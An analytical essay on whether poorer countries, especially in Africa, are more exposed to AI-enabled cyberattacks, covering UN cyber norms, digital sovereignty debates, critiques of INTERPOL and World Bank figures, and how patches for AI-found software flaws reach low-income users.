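The number of possible helpers creates a further problem. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, cites studies finding that someone who collapses in the street is less likely to get help when more people are nearby. Each bystander can leave it to the others, and nobody in particular is to blame if the victim dies. According to Miller, an authority such as a police officer can solve this by assigning tasks, or a shared norm can single out who should act. No global authority can assign tasks in response to cyberattacks, but states have agreed on some norms.

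### What states have already agreed

In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Two of the norms are directly relevant to protecting poorer countries.

Under the first norm, states should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state when malicious cyber activity hits its critical infrastructure, which can include hospitals, power grids and banks. They should also respond to requests to curb such activity when it comes from their own territory. A second expert group explained in 2021 that a state should offer whatever help it reasonably can, given its capacity and resources. The norm may also cover hosted AI models. If criminals attacked Ghana's power grid through a model running on American servers, Ghana could ask the United States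 to get the criminals' accounts closed, although the 2015 experts did not have this case in mind.

Under the second norm, states should encourage people who find vulnerabilities to report them responsibly, and should share information about available remedies. A government that learns of a fix for banking software should pass it on, including to countries with no relationship to the company that found the vulnerability. But the norm does not clearly prohibit an intelligence agency from keeping a vulnerability secret for its own use.

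Both norms are voluntary, so a state that ignores them breaks no treaty and faces no penalty. They place no duties directly on companies and do not settle who pays. The United States could follow both fully and still leave the whole $100 million bill to the countries under attack.

The assistance norm only partly solves the bystander problem. It covers any state that receives a request, so a government that appeals to the whole world has not singled anyone out. Malawi would do better to ask one capable state by name, preferably under an agreement the two made before the attack. It also needs officials who can recognise an attack on its banks and know whom to call.

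## The case for building capacity at home instead of relying on foreign companies

Some critics think that access to foreign models is the wrong goal for poorer countries, because a foreign company or government can withdraw it. Even if developers paid everything they owed and a wealthy state answered every call from Malawi, the country's protection would still depend on their continued help. A tool also protects nobody unless an institution can use it. On this view, a country needs its own people and institutions that can choose, run and if necessary replace the tools it depends on.

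### Access that somebody else can switch off

People who work on the AI divide usually describe it in terms of price, infrastructure and skills. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, Schoemaker adds that access can be revoked. A financial start-up can pay for a model, build its fraud detection around it and train its staff, then lose it overnight because of a decision in Washington, as happened with the export order of June 2026. The order also affected Canadians, so even a close alliance with the United States did not protect users.

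Suppose two health ministries use the same foreign model to sort security alerts from their hospitals. The first bought a finished service that nobody at the ministry understands. The second employs two analysts, stores its data in a standard format and tests a substitute every year. If the supplier withdraws, the first ministry stops noticing attacks, while the second can switch to the substitute after about a week of disruption. Schoemaker wants governments to make such switching possible by writing exit rights and open standards into their contracts. National ownership alone would not help, because users who can't leave a national model are still dependent on its supplier.

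Bulelani Jili, who teaches at Georgetown University, argues in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos raises questions about institutional capacity as well as access. He had already studied the problem in Kenya. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he argues that projects meant to give African states "digital sovereignty", or control over their technology, can deepen their dependence.

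Foreign companies control most of the layers of technology that a domestic project would depend on, so a government that gains control of one layer still depends on the others. American companies run the main platforms and Android, the operating system on most phones. Chinese companies make most of the cheap phones and build much of the infrastructure. African operators such as Safaricom and MTN sell the connections, but they rely on foreign equipment and finance.

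Training can also deepen dependence on foreign companies. Kenya's programmes in AI and cybersecurity are meant to make the country more independent, but Jili found that they bring global technology companies into public institutions and prepare workers for lower-value jobs. A hospital technician who has learned security only through one company's products may become more dependent on that company. Jili's findings are good evidence about who shapes the training, but weaker evidence that Kenya would be less dependent without it, since any plan for local capacity needs trained people.

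In *Building AI on African terms* (2026), Jili wants African governments to gain bargaining power over infrastructure, standards and data, but he calls complete autonomy unrealistic in the near term. He thinks laws that keep data inside a country achieve little if Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Huawei runs the servers, though he accepts such laws for sensitive health or security records. His position is therefore compatible with a country using a foreign model, as long as it could negotiate the terms and manage without the model.

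### A plan for an African AI safety institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that few African countries had begun to build this kind of capacity. Only 11 of the 41 measured (26.8%), counting all income groups, showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers collected data on 138 countries between November 2021 and November 2023. A country counted if they found evidence of a government framework, government action or work by non-state bodies.

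That standard was low enough that a digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy counted as Kenya's government framework, and Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three. The share of countries that could test a model was probably much smaller than 26.8%. The data are also three years old, and governments have written more policies since. iAfrica, a technology news site, reports that Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have released draft policies since January 2025 that identify dependence on American technology companies as a security threat. South Africa reached the same conclusion in a draft that it later withdrew because the AI tools used to help write it had invented citations.

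Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

1. Governments should base AI policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a role for the communities affected.
2. Africa should have its own AI safety institute.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people how AI works and how to recognise its risks.
4. An early warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
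5. The African Union, which has 55 member states, should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security for at least a decade.

The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks on the continent and represent African priorities abroad. It would also try to evaluate frontier models, which takes computing power that Africa mostly lacks. The continent has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. Even the flagship of the plan to build capacity at home would therefore need access from abroad. An institute in Nairobi could test an American model only if the developer gave it access, or if the model were open-weight and somebody supplied the computers.

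The proposals would also help the district hospital less than one might expect from their names. The early warning system would look for fake videos and incendiary posts, so incident response teams would still have to pass on warnings about flaws in medical records software. The yearly forum may be more useful, because one of its purposes would be to negotiate with technology companies for fair terms and better security on behalf of all members.

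### Who decides

When world leaders met at the United Nations in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects what governments outside the main AI powers wanted.

| Country | Income group | What its government said |
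|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | Low | Backed the UN's dialogue on AI governance and a fund for capacity-building |
| Bangladesh | Lower-middle | Asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| India | Lower-middle | Defended each nation's right to develop its own models |
| Pakistan | Lower-middle | Took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned against "a new form of gatekeeping" |
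| Nigeria | Lower-middle | Refused to let "paranoia" decide its technological future |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | Asked for an African stake in shaping the rules |
| Barbados | High | Wanted rules that every state has had the chance to shape |

These governments wanted different things. Bangladesh asked for the kind of access that critics consider the wrong goal, and Nigeria was more worried about excessive caution than about dependence. But the demand for a say in AI governance was widespread. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, quotes DR Congo's foreign minister telling the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

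Poorer countries have little say in the technical bodies either. Segun and colleagues list the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2025 as Kenya, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Australia, France, Singapore, the EU, the UK and the US. Kenya was the only African member, the only poorer country and the only member without a dedicated institute. Its technology envoy represented it instead.

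Giving poorer countries a say in AI safety can improve decisions. If Ghanaians helped write the tests for dangerous models, the tests might cover mobile-money fraud as well as attacks on corporate networks. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* argues that most developing countries have no part in setting thresholds or deciding what counts as harm. Having a say can also matter even when it doesn't change the outcome.

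Officials who strike a voter's name from the register wrong her by treating her as someone whose view does not count, even if her candidate would have lost by a million votes anyway. Similarly, a small state that nobody consults on AI rules has to live with a decision that others made without considering its people, while a state that is outvoted can at least demand reasons and argue for a change later.

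The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers another reason. On his account of freedom, someone with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, Ghana's network defenders depend on a developer's goodwill if it can cut off their access without giving notice, reasons or a chance to appeal, even if it never does. Rights to notice, reasons and an appeal would reduce that dependence without giving Ghana a veto.

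Both arguments concern people, so they are weaker when a government ignores its own citizens and represents them poorly. Formal participation also means little if a ministry can't afford to send anyone. In April 2026 the G77, a coalition of developing countries, asked the organisers of the UN dialogue for travel support in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026).

### Aligning with a great power or coordinating with others

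According to Chatham House, a country that can't build frontier models has two ways to deal with those that can. It can align with the United States or China, offering public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to models or help with infrastructure. Or it can coordinate with other states in the same position.

Aligning with the United States or China has an advantage, since the next leap in cyber capability will probably come from a company in one of those countries. But a partner country has no guarantee of getting the newest model in a crisis. Chatham House also sees only a weak link between building AI infrastructure and defending networks, so a government could host a large data centre and still have no one to help when its hospitals go offline.

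Chatham House prefers coordination. Its plan would strengthen the network of safety institutes, which was not designed for political action, so that members could share threat information and support cross-border response teams. States would also negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, and could appeal to their shared interest in keeping customers' trust and preventing disruption that spreads through many systems. Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host emergency channels between governments.

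This advice was meant for middle powers. Among poorer countries, DR Congo could bargain with its cobalt, which its prime minister linked at the UN to AI infrastructure. Malawi's best asset is probably membership of a larger group. Even the African Union might have limited influence over Anthropic, because African customers bring in little revenue, but a bloc that included India would be harder to ignore.

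Governments can also combine the two strategies. Kenya belongs to the network of institutes, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme there in 2024. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes how the United States and China compete for influence in Africa partly by supporting AI capacity-building. That competition gives African governments some room to bargain, as long as they avoid contracts that make it too expensive to switch sides.

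### Cost, speed and size

Critics say poor states can't afford to build AI capacity at home. Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* points out that advanced AI requires expensive computers, steady power and experts who may soon leave, while governments are struggling to pay their debts and wage bills. Africa's data centres alone could need $20 billion of investment, according to an estimate in the news outlet Semafor, although the same article argues that African pension funds and other investors could provide it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises leaders to secure access to frontier capabilities first, and not to try to own every model and data centre.

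Cost is a strong objection to building a national frontier model, but Jili and Schoemaker don't ask for one. A response team, a second technician and a lawyer who can negotiate exit rights cost far less than a data centre. A country also needs these people to make use of the access foreign companies provide.

Delay is the more serious problem. Attackers can already download capable open-weight models, and a new institute would need years to hire staff and earn trust. A hospital that refused foreign help in the meantime would be exposed to attacks for the sake of later independence. Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* acknowledges that collective control is slower to build, but suggests that it will be harder to take away. This trade-off is a reason to start early, but it doesn't justify refusing useful foreign tools now.

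Small states can reduce the cost by sharing an institute. Suppose an institute that tests AI systems needs $4 million a year for computers and specialists, plus $200,000 for local staff in each country it serves. Ten countries with their own institutes would spend a total of $42 million a year. If they shared one, they would spend $6 million, or $600,000 each. Schoemaker describes a similar approach to computing power in the UN Development Programme's timbuktoo initiative, which is setting up shared computers for African start-ups and universities.

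Countries can share an institute for tests and negotiations, but not for installing patches, because each hospital needs someone on site. A shared institute is also foreign to most of its members, and it might serve its host country first in an emergency. It gives spies a single target as well. Segun and colleagues mention a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters through the building's cameras, an accusation the Chinese government denied.

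### Governments that misuse the tools

When a country builds its own capacity, somebody at home controls it, often the government. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, note that both authoritarian and democratic states have taken up the idea. Global Policy's *Re-imagining Africa’s sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world* argues that some ruling parties in Africa use digital sovereignty to strengthen their hold on power, for example by exploiting biometric data in election campaigns. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, but activists feared the police would use the cameras against the opposition.

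Tools for cyber defence carry a similar danger, since a model that finds flaws in phones can help a ministry break into a journalist's phone. A foreign company's ability to revoke access is a safeguard against this. Anthropic could close the account of a ministry that it caught spying on journalists, but nobody abroad could stop a ministry that ran a model on its own computers. Supporters of home capacity have to accept this risk, because the independence that prevents a foreign company from shutting down a hospital's defences also prevents it from shutting down the tools of a secret police force.

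But foreign companies have not been a dependable check on government abuse. Uganda's police bought their cameras from Huawei, and the June export order was unrelated to how African governments treat their critics. Local courts, journalists and regulators are closer to the abuse and can challenge it where they are free to act. Segun and colleagues put human rights first among their proposals partly for this reason.

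Governments and donors can also choose which capacity to build first. Backups, patching and incident response help hospitals but are of little use against dissidents. Giving an interior ministry a model that writes exploits is much riskier. A response team that answers to a civilian regulator and has no power to search phones would give a country most of the protection it needs now, with much less risk to its people.

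## Are poorer countries more exposed to AI-enabled attacks?

A country has a stronger claim to help with cyber defence if attacks endanger its people more than they endanger others. The evidence on whether this is true of poorer countries is mixed. They are probably attacked less often than rich countries, but an attempt against them is probably more likely to succeed, and the same loss does more harm where incomes are low. Nobody has measured all of this for AI-enabled attacks, and some of the most quoted figures don't measure what they appear to.

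Expected harm is how often attackers strike, multiplied by how often they succeed and by how much a loss hurts. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per 1,000 people a year | 40 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 5% |
| Average loss when it succeeds | $2,000 | $200 |
| Loss per person a year | $0.80 | $0.10 |
| Income per person | $60,000 | $1,000 |
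| Loss as a share of income | 0.0013% | 0.01% |

The rich country faces four times as many attempts and loses eight times as much money per person, but the poor country loses seven and a half times as much relative to its income. Quoting only one row can therefore make either country look worse off.

### Where attackers strike

*The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, provides the widest evidence on how often cyber incidents occur. It draws on a software search of almost 5 million news articles in 98 languages, published from 2017 to 2022, which found about 27,000 incidents in 179 countries. It combines these with a University of Maryland database of about 11,000 incidents, which records motives and industries but has thin coverage of low-income countries because it relies heavily on English-language sources.

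In both databases, most of the victims were in high-income countries. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024) reports that developing countries account for about 30% of disclosed incidents. The World Bank's "developing" group includes upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil and has more than four-fifths of the world's people. Developing countries therefore have roughly a tenth as many disclosed incidents per person as high-income countries.

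Poorer countries are not obviously catching up with richer ones in disclosed incidents. From 2014 to 2023, these incidents grew by an average of 37% a year in upper-middle-income countries, 22% in high-income countries and 17% in lower-middle-income countries.

Attackers wanted money in 80% of incidents in high-income countries but in 41% of those in developing countries, where protest motivated about a third and political espionage a sixth. About 30% of incidents in developing countries hit public administration. These differences may partly reflect which incidents become public. Everyone can see when hackers deface a ministry's website, but a bank can keep a theft quiet if no law requires disclosure. Vergara Cobos raises the same concern and estimates that over 40% of incidents worldwide go unreported.

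These data end in 2023, before AI could do much of an attacker's work, so they describe earlier conditions and can't show how AI has changed them.

### How INTERPOL arrived at 55 per cent

The best-known figure on AI comes from the *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* by INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation. For the report, 36 of INTERPOL's 49 African member countries answered a survey about 2025. The report states that 55% of cybercrime cases involved AI in some capacity. INTERPOL's August announcement (2026) made the stronger claim that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa".

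INTERPOL's 55% figure probably counts the agencies that see AI in their cases, not the share of cybercrime that involves AI. It combines the 47% that answered "occasionally" with the 8% that answered "frequently", and the other options were rarely, never and not sure. These percentages match 17 and 3 out of 36 countries. If so, 20 countries reported seeing AI at least occasionally, but AI could have played a part in 5% of African cybercrime or in 60%. To measure that share, police would have had to check each case for traces of AI, and they almost certainly didn't.

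The agencies' own judgements are also weak evidence. INTERPOL found that only 8% of intelligence analysts had advanced expertise in AI and that most frontline officers had no training in recognising AI-generated content. An officer could miss a cloned voice, or mistake a person's well-written email for AI output. The survey also covered only Africa, so it can't show whether criminals use AI more there than in Europe.

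AI's role is clearer in some individual cases. In Uganda, fraudsters circulated a deepfake video of a prominent public figure to promote an investment scheme, and victims lost more than $2 million.

### South Africa's 92 per cent of ransomware detections

INTERPOL compared the survey with data from security companies to "eliminate reporting bias". But those data have their own bias, because a company's software can detect attacks only on the machines and networks it monitors.

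TrendAI, one of these companies, recorded 92% of its African ransomware detections in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country with about 4% of the continent's people. That share may partly reflect where the company's software is installed, not just where attacks occur. Suppose two countries each face 10,000 attempted attacks, and the software monitors 46% of the targets in one and 4% in the other. It would record 4,600 attempts in the first country and 400 in the second, so the first would have 92% of the detections even though both faced the same number of attempts.

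Something like this seems to have happened in TrendAI's data. It recorded 16,997 ransomware detections in Cabo Verde, which has about half a million people, and 5,822 in Nigeria, which has well over 200 million. Cabo Verde's rate per person is therefore more than a thousand times Nigeria's. This gap is much more likely to come from TrendAI having a few large customers in Cabo Verde, or from one infected network there setting off thousands of alerts, than from a real difference in how often the two countries are attacked.

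Counts of other threats give South Africa very different shares.

| What was counted in Africa | Who counted | South Africa's share | Next or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware detections | TrendAI | 92% | Cabo Verde, 4% |
| Systems with exploitable flaws | Shadowserver Foundation | 43.6% | Kenya, 11.9% |
| Phishing detections | SOCRadar | Almost 40% | Mauritius, 22% |
| Botnet detections (signs of hijacked computers) | FortiGuard Labs | 9.1% | Angola, 38% |

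The Shadowserver figure is the most useful of the four. Shadowserver, a nonprofit, scans the internet from outside, so its count doesn't depend on who has bought its software. It still found that over two-fifths of the exposed systems were in South Africa. South Africa therefore probably offers attackers far more targets than most of its neighbours, which supports the view that richer, more digitised economies attract more attacks. The 92% figure adds very little further support for that view.

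Low numbers elsewhere are poor evidence of safety. INTERPOL thinks Central Africa's small ransomware count reflects underreporting, and 89% of the agencies it surveyed called underreporting a problem. It lists only five African countries with a deadline of three days or less for disclosing a breach: Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Mauritius and Ghana. A country that neither monitors its networks nor requires disclosure will appear to have few attacks in all of these datasets.

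### Weak defences and cheaper attacks

The claim that attacks succeed more often in poorer countries rests mostly on reasoning. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) argues that advanced models cut the time and cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that attackers can exploit them faster than defenders can patch them. Banks everywhere rely on the same software and service providers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. The IMF concludes that emerging and developing economies, which have less money for defence, "may be disproportionately exposed" because attackers can seek out regions with weaker defences.

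The IMF gave no figures by income group to support this. In a longer IMF note from June, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry more about scale than about new kinds of attack, because shared technology lets a breach spread quickly and widely. That concern applies to a bank in Malawi even if no criminal targets the country.

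There is some indirect evidence that poorer countries have weaker defences. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* puts yearly cybersecurity spending at $1 per person in India and Mexico, against $30 in the United States and Canada. Vergara Cobos and colleagues note that most low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in the bottom half of an ITU index of national cybersecurity commitments. However, the index gives credit for laws and strategies that may do little to stop an attack. In INTERPOL's survey, 66% of agencies reported that ransomware victims could not recover their encrypted files. Slow patching would make successful attacks even more likely.

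The World Bank's *From Fiction to Reality* comes closest to testing this. Between 2014 and 2023, incidents slightly more than tripled in countries with weak cybersecurity and doubled in countries where it was stronger, as one would expect if defences work. But the number of incidents depends on both how many attacks are attempted and what share succeed, so attackers may simply have become more interested in the countries with weaker defences.

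The main counterargument is that criminals target wealth. They can steal more from a bank in Ohio than from one in Malawi, and ransomware cannot encrypt a clinic's paper records. Vergara Cobos agrees that rich countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom are the most exposed to threats. She suggests that the highest risk relative to protection may be in certain middle-income countries, which have put enough of their economies online to be worth attacking but have not yet protected them. On that view, the poorest countries are partly shielded by how little they have digitised, but become more exposed as they develop.

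AI could expose poorer countries to more attacks by making small targets profitable. Suppose an attack on a bank in Ohio has a 2% chance of yielding $1 million, so it is worth $20,000 on average. An attack on a bank in Malawi has a 20% chance of yielding $20,000, so it is worth $4,000. If each attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labour, only the Ohio attack is profitable. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the Malawi attack becomes profitable too, although the Ohio bank remains the better target.

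How far this has happened is uncertain. In AISI's simulated networks, a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that were the only expense, almost any bank would be worth attacking. But attackers must also negotiate ransoms and launder money, and they will prefer large victims as long as those steps take people's time. If the whole operation becomes cheaper, older data on who gets attacked will understate the risk to poorer countries in particular.

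### The breach of a North African government body

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a rare documented case of an AI-enabled attack on a government in Africa. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude throughout its operations, which targeted more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe, but the targets also included a government technology authority in North Africa.

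The group took the authority's entire credential database. The stolen data included more than 300,000 national identity records and official registry data on more than 500,000 companies.

Unlike passwords, identity numbers and dates of birth are hard to change, so the exposure may last for decades. INTERPOL describes how criminals in Africa combine real personal data with invented details to open bank accounts, take out mobile loans and register SIM cards. A victim may learn of the fraud only when a lender demands repayment. The company data could help a foreign intelligence service work out who does business with whom. Anthropic did not report that anyone had sold the records or used them for fraud, so the known harm is the loss of control over them.

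The case shows one way digitising can increase the harm an attack does. A state that keeps identity files in hundreds of local offices can't lose them all at once. Moving them to a central authority improves services, but it also means a single successful attack can expose hundreds of thousands of people.

This case is weaker evidence about how often poorer countries suffer such attacks. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. It also did not name the country. Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia are lower-middle-income countries, but Algeria and Libya are upper-middle-income, so the victim may not be one of the poorer countries. Attackers also did comparable damage before AI could do such work for them. The World Bank mentions a 2025 attack on Morocco's social security fund that leaked the personal and financial details of nearly two million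 people, and does not suggest that AI played a part.

The group did not need the models Anthropic had restricted. Anthropic found misuse of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in its cyber cases, but none of Fable or Mythos. So restricting the strongest models would not have protected these 300,000 people from this attack.

### What a loss does to a poorer country

INTERPOL reports that losses from cybercrime in Africa reached $484 million in 2025, up from $192 million the year before, while the number of victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributes the increase in victims mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen credentials and automated deception.

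INTERPOL cites Microsoft for the loss figures. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) cites the World Economic Forum and calls the two amounts the "total value of cybercrime". But the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025) presents them as the results of two police operations, Serengeti and Serengeti 2.0, which INTERPOL itself coordinated.

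The first operation ran for two months in 19 African countries, and the $193 million was the worldwide loss linked to its cases, according to INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024). The second ran from June to August 2025 in 18 African countries and the United Kingdom, according to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). One cryptocurrency scheme in Zambia accounted for 65,000 of the victims and about $300 million of the losses linked to the second operation. Without that scheme, the 2025 totals would be about $185 million and 23,000 victims, both lower than in 2024. INTERPOL's account of the scheme mentions advertising campaigns and apps, but not AI.

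So the rise is evidence that police broke up one very large fraud, not that cybercrime in Africa more than doubled, let alone that AI was the reason. INTERPOL also cites an estimate of at least $5 billion in direct damage across Africa in 2025, about ten times the total from the police operation.

The Zambian case is more useful for judging how much a loss hurts. The average victim lost about $4,600, which is about three weeks' average income in the United States but nearly four years' income for someone at the upper limit of the low-income category. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because people who can put thousands of dollars into cryptocurrency are better off than their neighbours, and some victims may have lived abroad.

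Smaller thefts can hurt too. In Kenya, criminals used about 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025 to steal an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets, or about $31 per card. That is nearly ten days' income for someone earning $1,176 a year, the bottom of Kenya's income group. An American bank might not investigate a loss that small. Customers often bear such losses themselves.

An attack on a government can hurt everyone who depends on it. In 2022, ransomware hit almost 30 public bodies in Costa Rica, then an upper-middle-income country, and disrupted taxes, customs and social security for 56 days. Vergara Cobos and colleagues estimate that this cost about $30 million a day, or 2.3% of GDP in total. The estimate is rough, but few companies are so large that disrupting one could cost the United States a similar share of its GDP. In Nigeria, a ransomware attack on the customs service in August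 2025 stopped cargo clearance at the main ports and led to an estimated $18 million in storage fees.

### Would fewer attacks make a country richer?

The World Bank's most quoted estimate is that a developing country's GDP per person could be 1.5% higher if it moved from the most attacked quarter of countries to the least attacked. This would mean cutting its major disclosed incidents from about 50 to 7 over the study period. For a country at the upper limit of the low-income category, the gain would be about $18 per person a year. India spends $1 per person on cybersecurity. If the estimate is right and spending at India's level could achieve that reduction in incidents, few public investments would return as much.

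The method can't establish that cyber incidents reduce GDP, though. Vergara Cobos and colleagues compared changes in incidents with changes in GDP per person within each country, after removing the effects of shocks that hit every country in the same year, such as the pandemic. They also adjusted for population and digital development. This accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as Malawi's long-standing poverty, but not for events that strike one country in one year. A coup, for example, can cause a recession and also prompt attacks by protest hackers, who are behind about a third of disclosed incidents in developing countries. Incidents would then rise as GDP fell, even if the hacking did no economic damage.

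Causation could also run the other way, because a government in recession may cut its security budget and suffer more breaches. Other biases could hide some of the true cost, because a growing economy connects more computers and supports more journalists, and so may have more disclosed incidents. We can't tell which effect is larger. The estimate is also imprecise, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the link between incidents and GDP is 15 times the lower end.

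Vergara Cobos and colleagues cautiously call their results "indicative correlations". The World Bank's publicity was less cautious, saying that a developing country that reduces incidents "could boost GDP per capita by 1.5% within a decade" (World Bank, 2024). Even if that were true on average, it would offer little to a country that already has only seven disclosed incidents, and many of the poorest countries may have that few.

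A second test in the same paper gives better grounds for spending on defence. Vergara Cobos and colleagues compared industries within countries. They estimated each industry's exposure to attacks from its exposure in a benchmark country, and corrected for the bias this can cause. For a given level of exposure, industries grew faster in countries with stronger commitments to cybersecurity, such as a national response team, a cybercrime law and public awareness campaigns. A coup or a recession that hurt every industry equally would not produce this pattern. Better economic management by the governments that adopt such measures could explain the result only if it favoured the industries most exposed to attack.

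## Do fixes and warnings reach poorer countries?

The head-start argument works only if patches reach places such as Malawi. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported to them. The number of those fixes that reached poorer countries is much harder to establish.

### From discovery to installation

Anthropic's public dashboard of the open-source flaws its models have found includes a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, the platform the district hospital uses to send disease counts to its ministry. The flaw lets an attacker insert commands into the database (Anthropic, 2026).

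An AI model first flags a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic says this human checking limits the pace of the process, and that some confirmed flaws are still unreported. Anthropic also sends maintainers some unchecked findings, in some cases at their request.

Whoever finds a software vulnerability reports it privately to the maintainers. Anthropic explains that, by convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner, so that users have time to update. The delay protects users of open-source software less well, because anyone can read the patch as soon as it is released.

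| Step | Anthropic's open-source count by 2 November 2026 | How a poorer country can fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| A model flags a possible flaw | 37,966 | Nobody scans software that only one poor country uses |
| An outside firm checks it | 6,376 checked, 6,009 real | Little difference between countries |
| Maintainers get a report | 5,087, in 680 projects | A local project may have nobody to read it |
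| Maintainers release a patch | 629 | The patch may fit only newer versions |
| Users install it | Not counted | Too few staff, old equipment, unlicensed copies, cost |

Poorer countries are most likely to fall behind at the last step, which is installing the fix. Maintainers usually write patches only for recent versions, so a hospital running an older version has to upgrade the whole system first, and its computers may be too old for that. People who use unlicensed copies of commercial software may get no updates, or may switch them off because they fear the vendor will detect the copy. Downloads are expensive on a metered connection, and a power cut halfway through an update can leave a computer unusable. A technician with no backup has a good reason to put off an update that might stop the hospital's records system from working.

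Software on a central server is much easier to fix across a whole country than small components inside devices. If a health ministry runs DHIS2 on one national server, one administrator can protect every hospital that reports through it. Anthropic's list includes a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in many routers and other connected devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a server's identity. After wolfSSL's maintainers fix such a flaw, each device maker has to build the fix into its own update, and each owner has to install that update. Makers will probably never release the update for cheap routers they no longer support.

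A good measure of delay would compare how long similar organisations in rich and poor countries take to install the same patch. Anthropic's figures can't provide this because they don't cover anything past the maintainer. Shadowserver's scans come closer, but the African figures that INTERPOL published give each country's share of the exposed systems, not the proportion of its own systems that are exposed. South Africa had nearly four times as many exposed systems as Kenya, but if it had ten times as many systems in total, it would still have patched a larger share of them than Kenya had. The claim that poorer countries patch later is therefore based here on the obstacles they face, not on measured delays.

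Hospitals in rich countries also install patches late. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had discovered and kept for its own use. Two months later, criminals used a leaked NSA tool to exploit the flaw in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which hit computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

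### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic has counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that Glasswing partners found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This updates the earlier figure of 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's own open-source scans added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its figures come from a survey of only some partners.

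The October figures don't show how many flaws partners fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't work this out, because Anthropic's public record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. When it launched the project, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the fixes it could disclose, so it would be reasonable to ask for a total.

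Anthropic's reports of flaws in open-source software are easier to track. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%, according to a copy of the dashboard text posted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and they had patched 629, or 12%. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

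That calculation probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be wrong, and others were only weeks old. Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first. Anthropic's spring figures, in an article on longform.social, show that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 high or critical flaws (14%), more than twice the share for all flaws in May.

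VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, and calls this a "staggering failure". KIberblick explains that the 217 are only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers released, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of patches. Dividing either number by 37,966 also makes little sense, because maintainers had never seen most of those findings. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has some commercial interest in the comparison.

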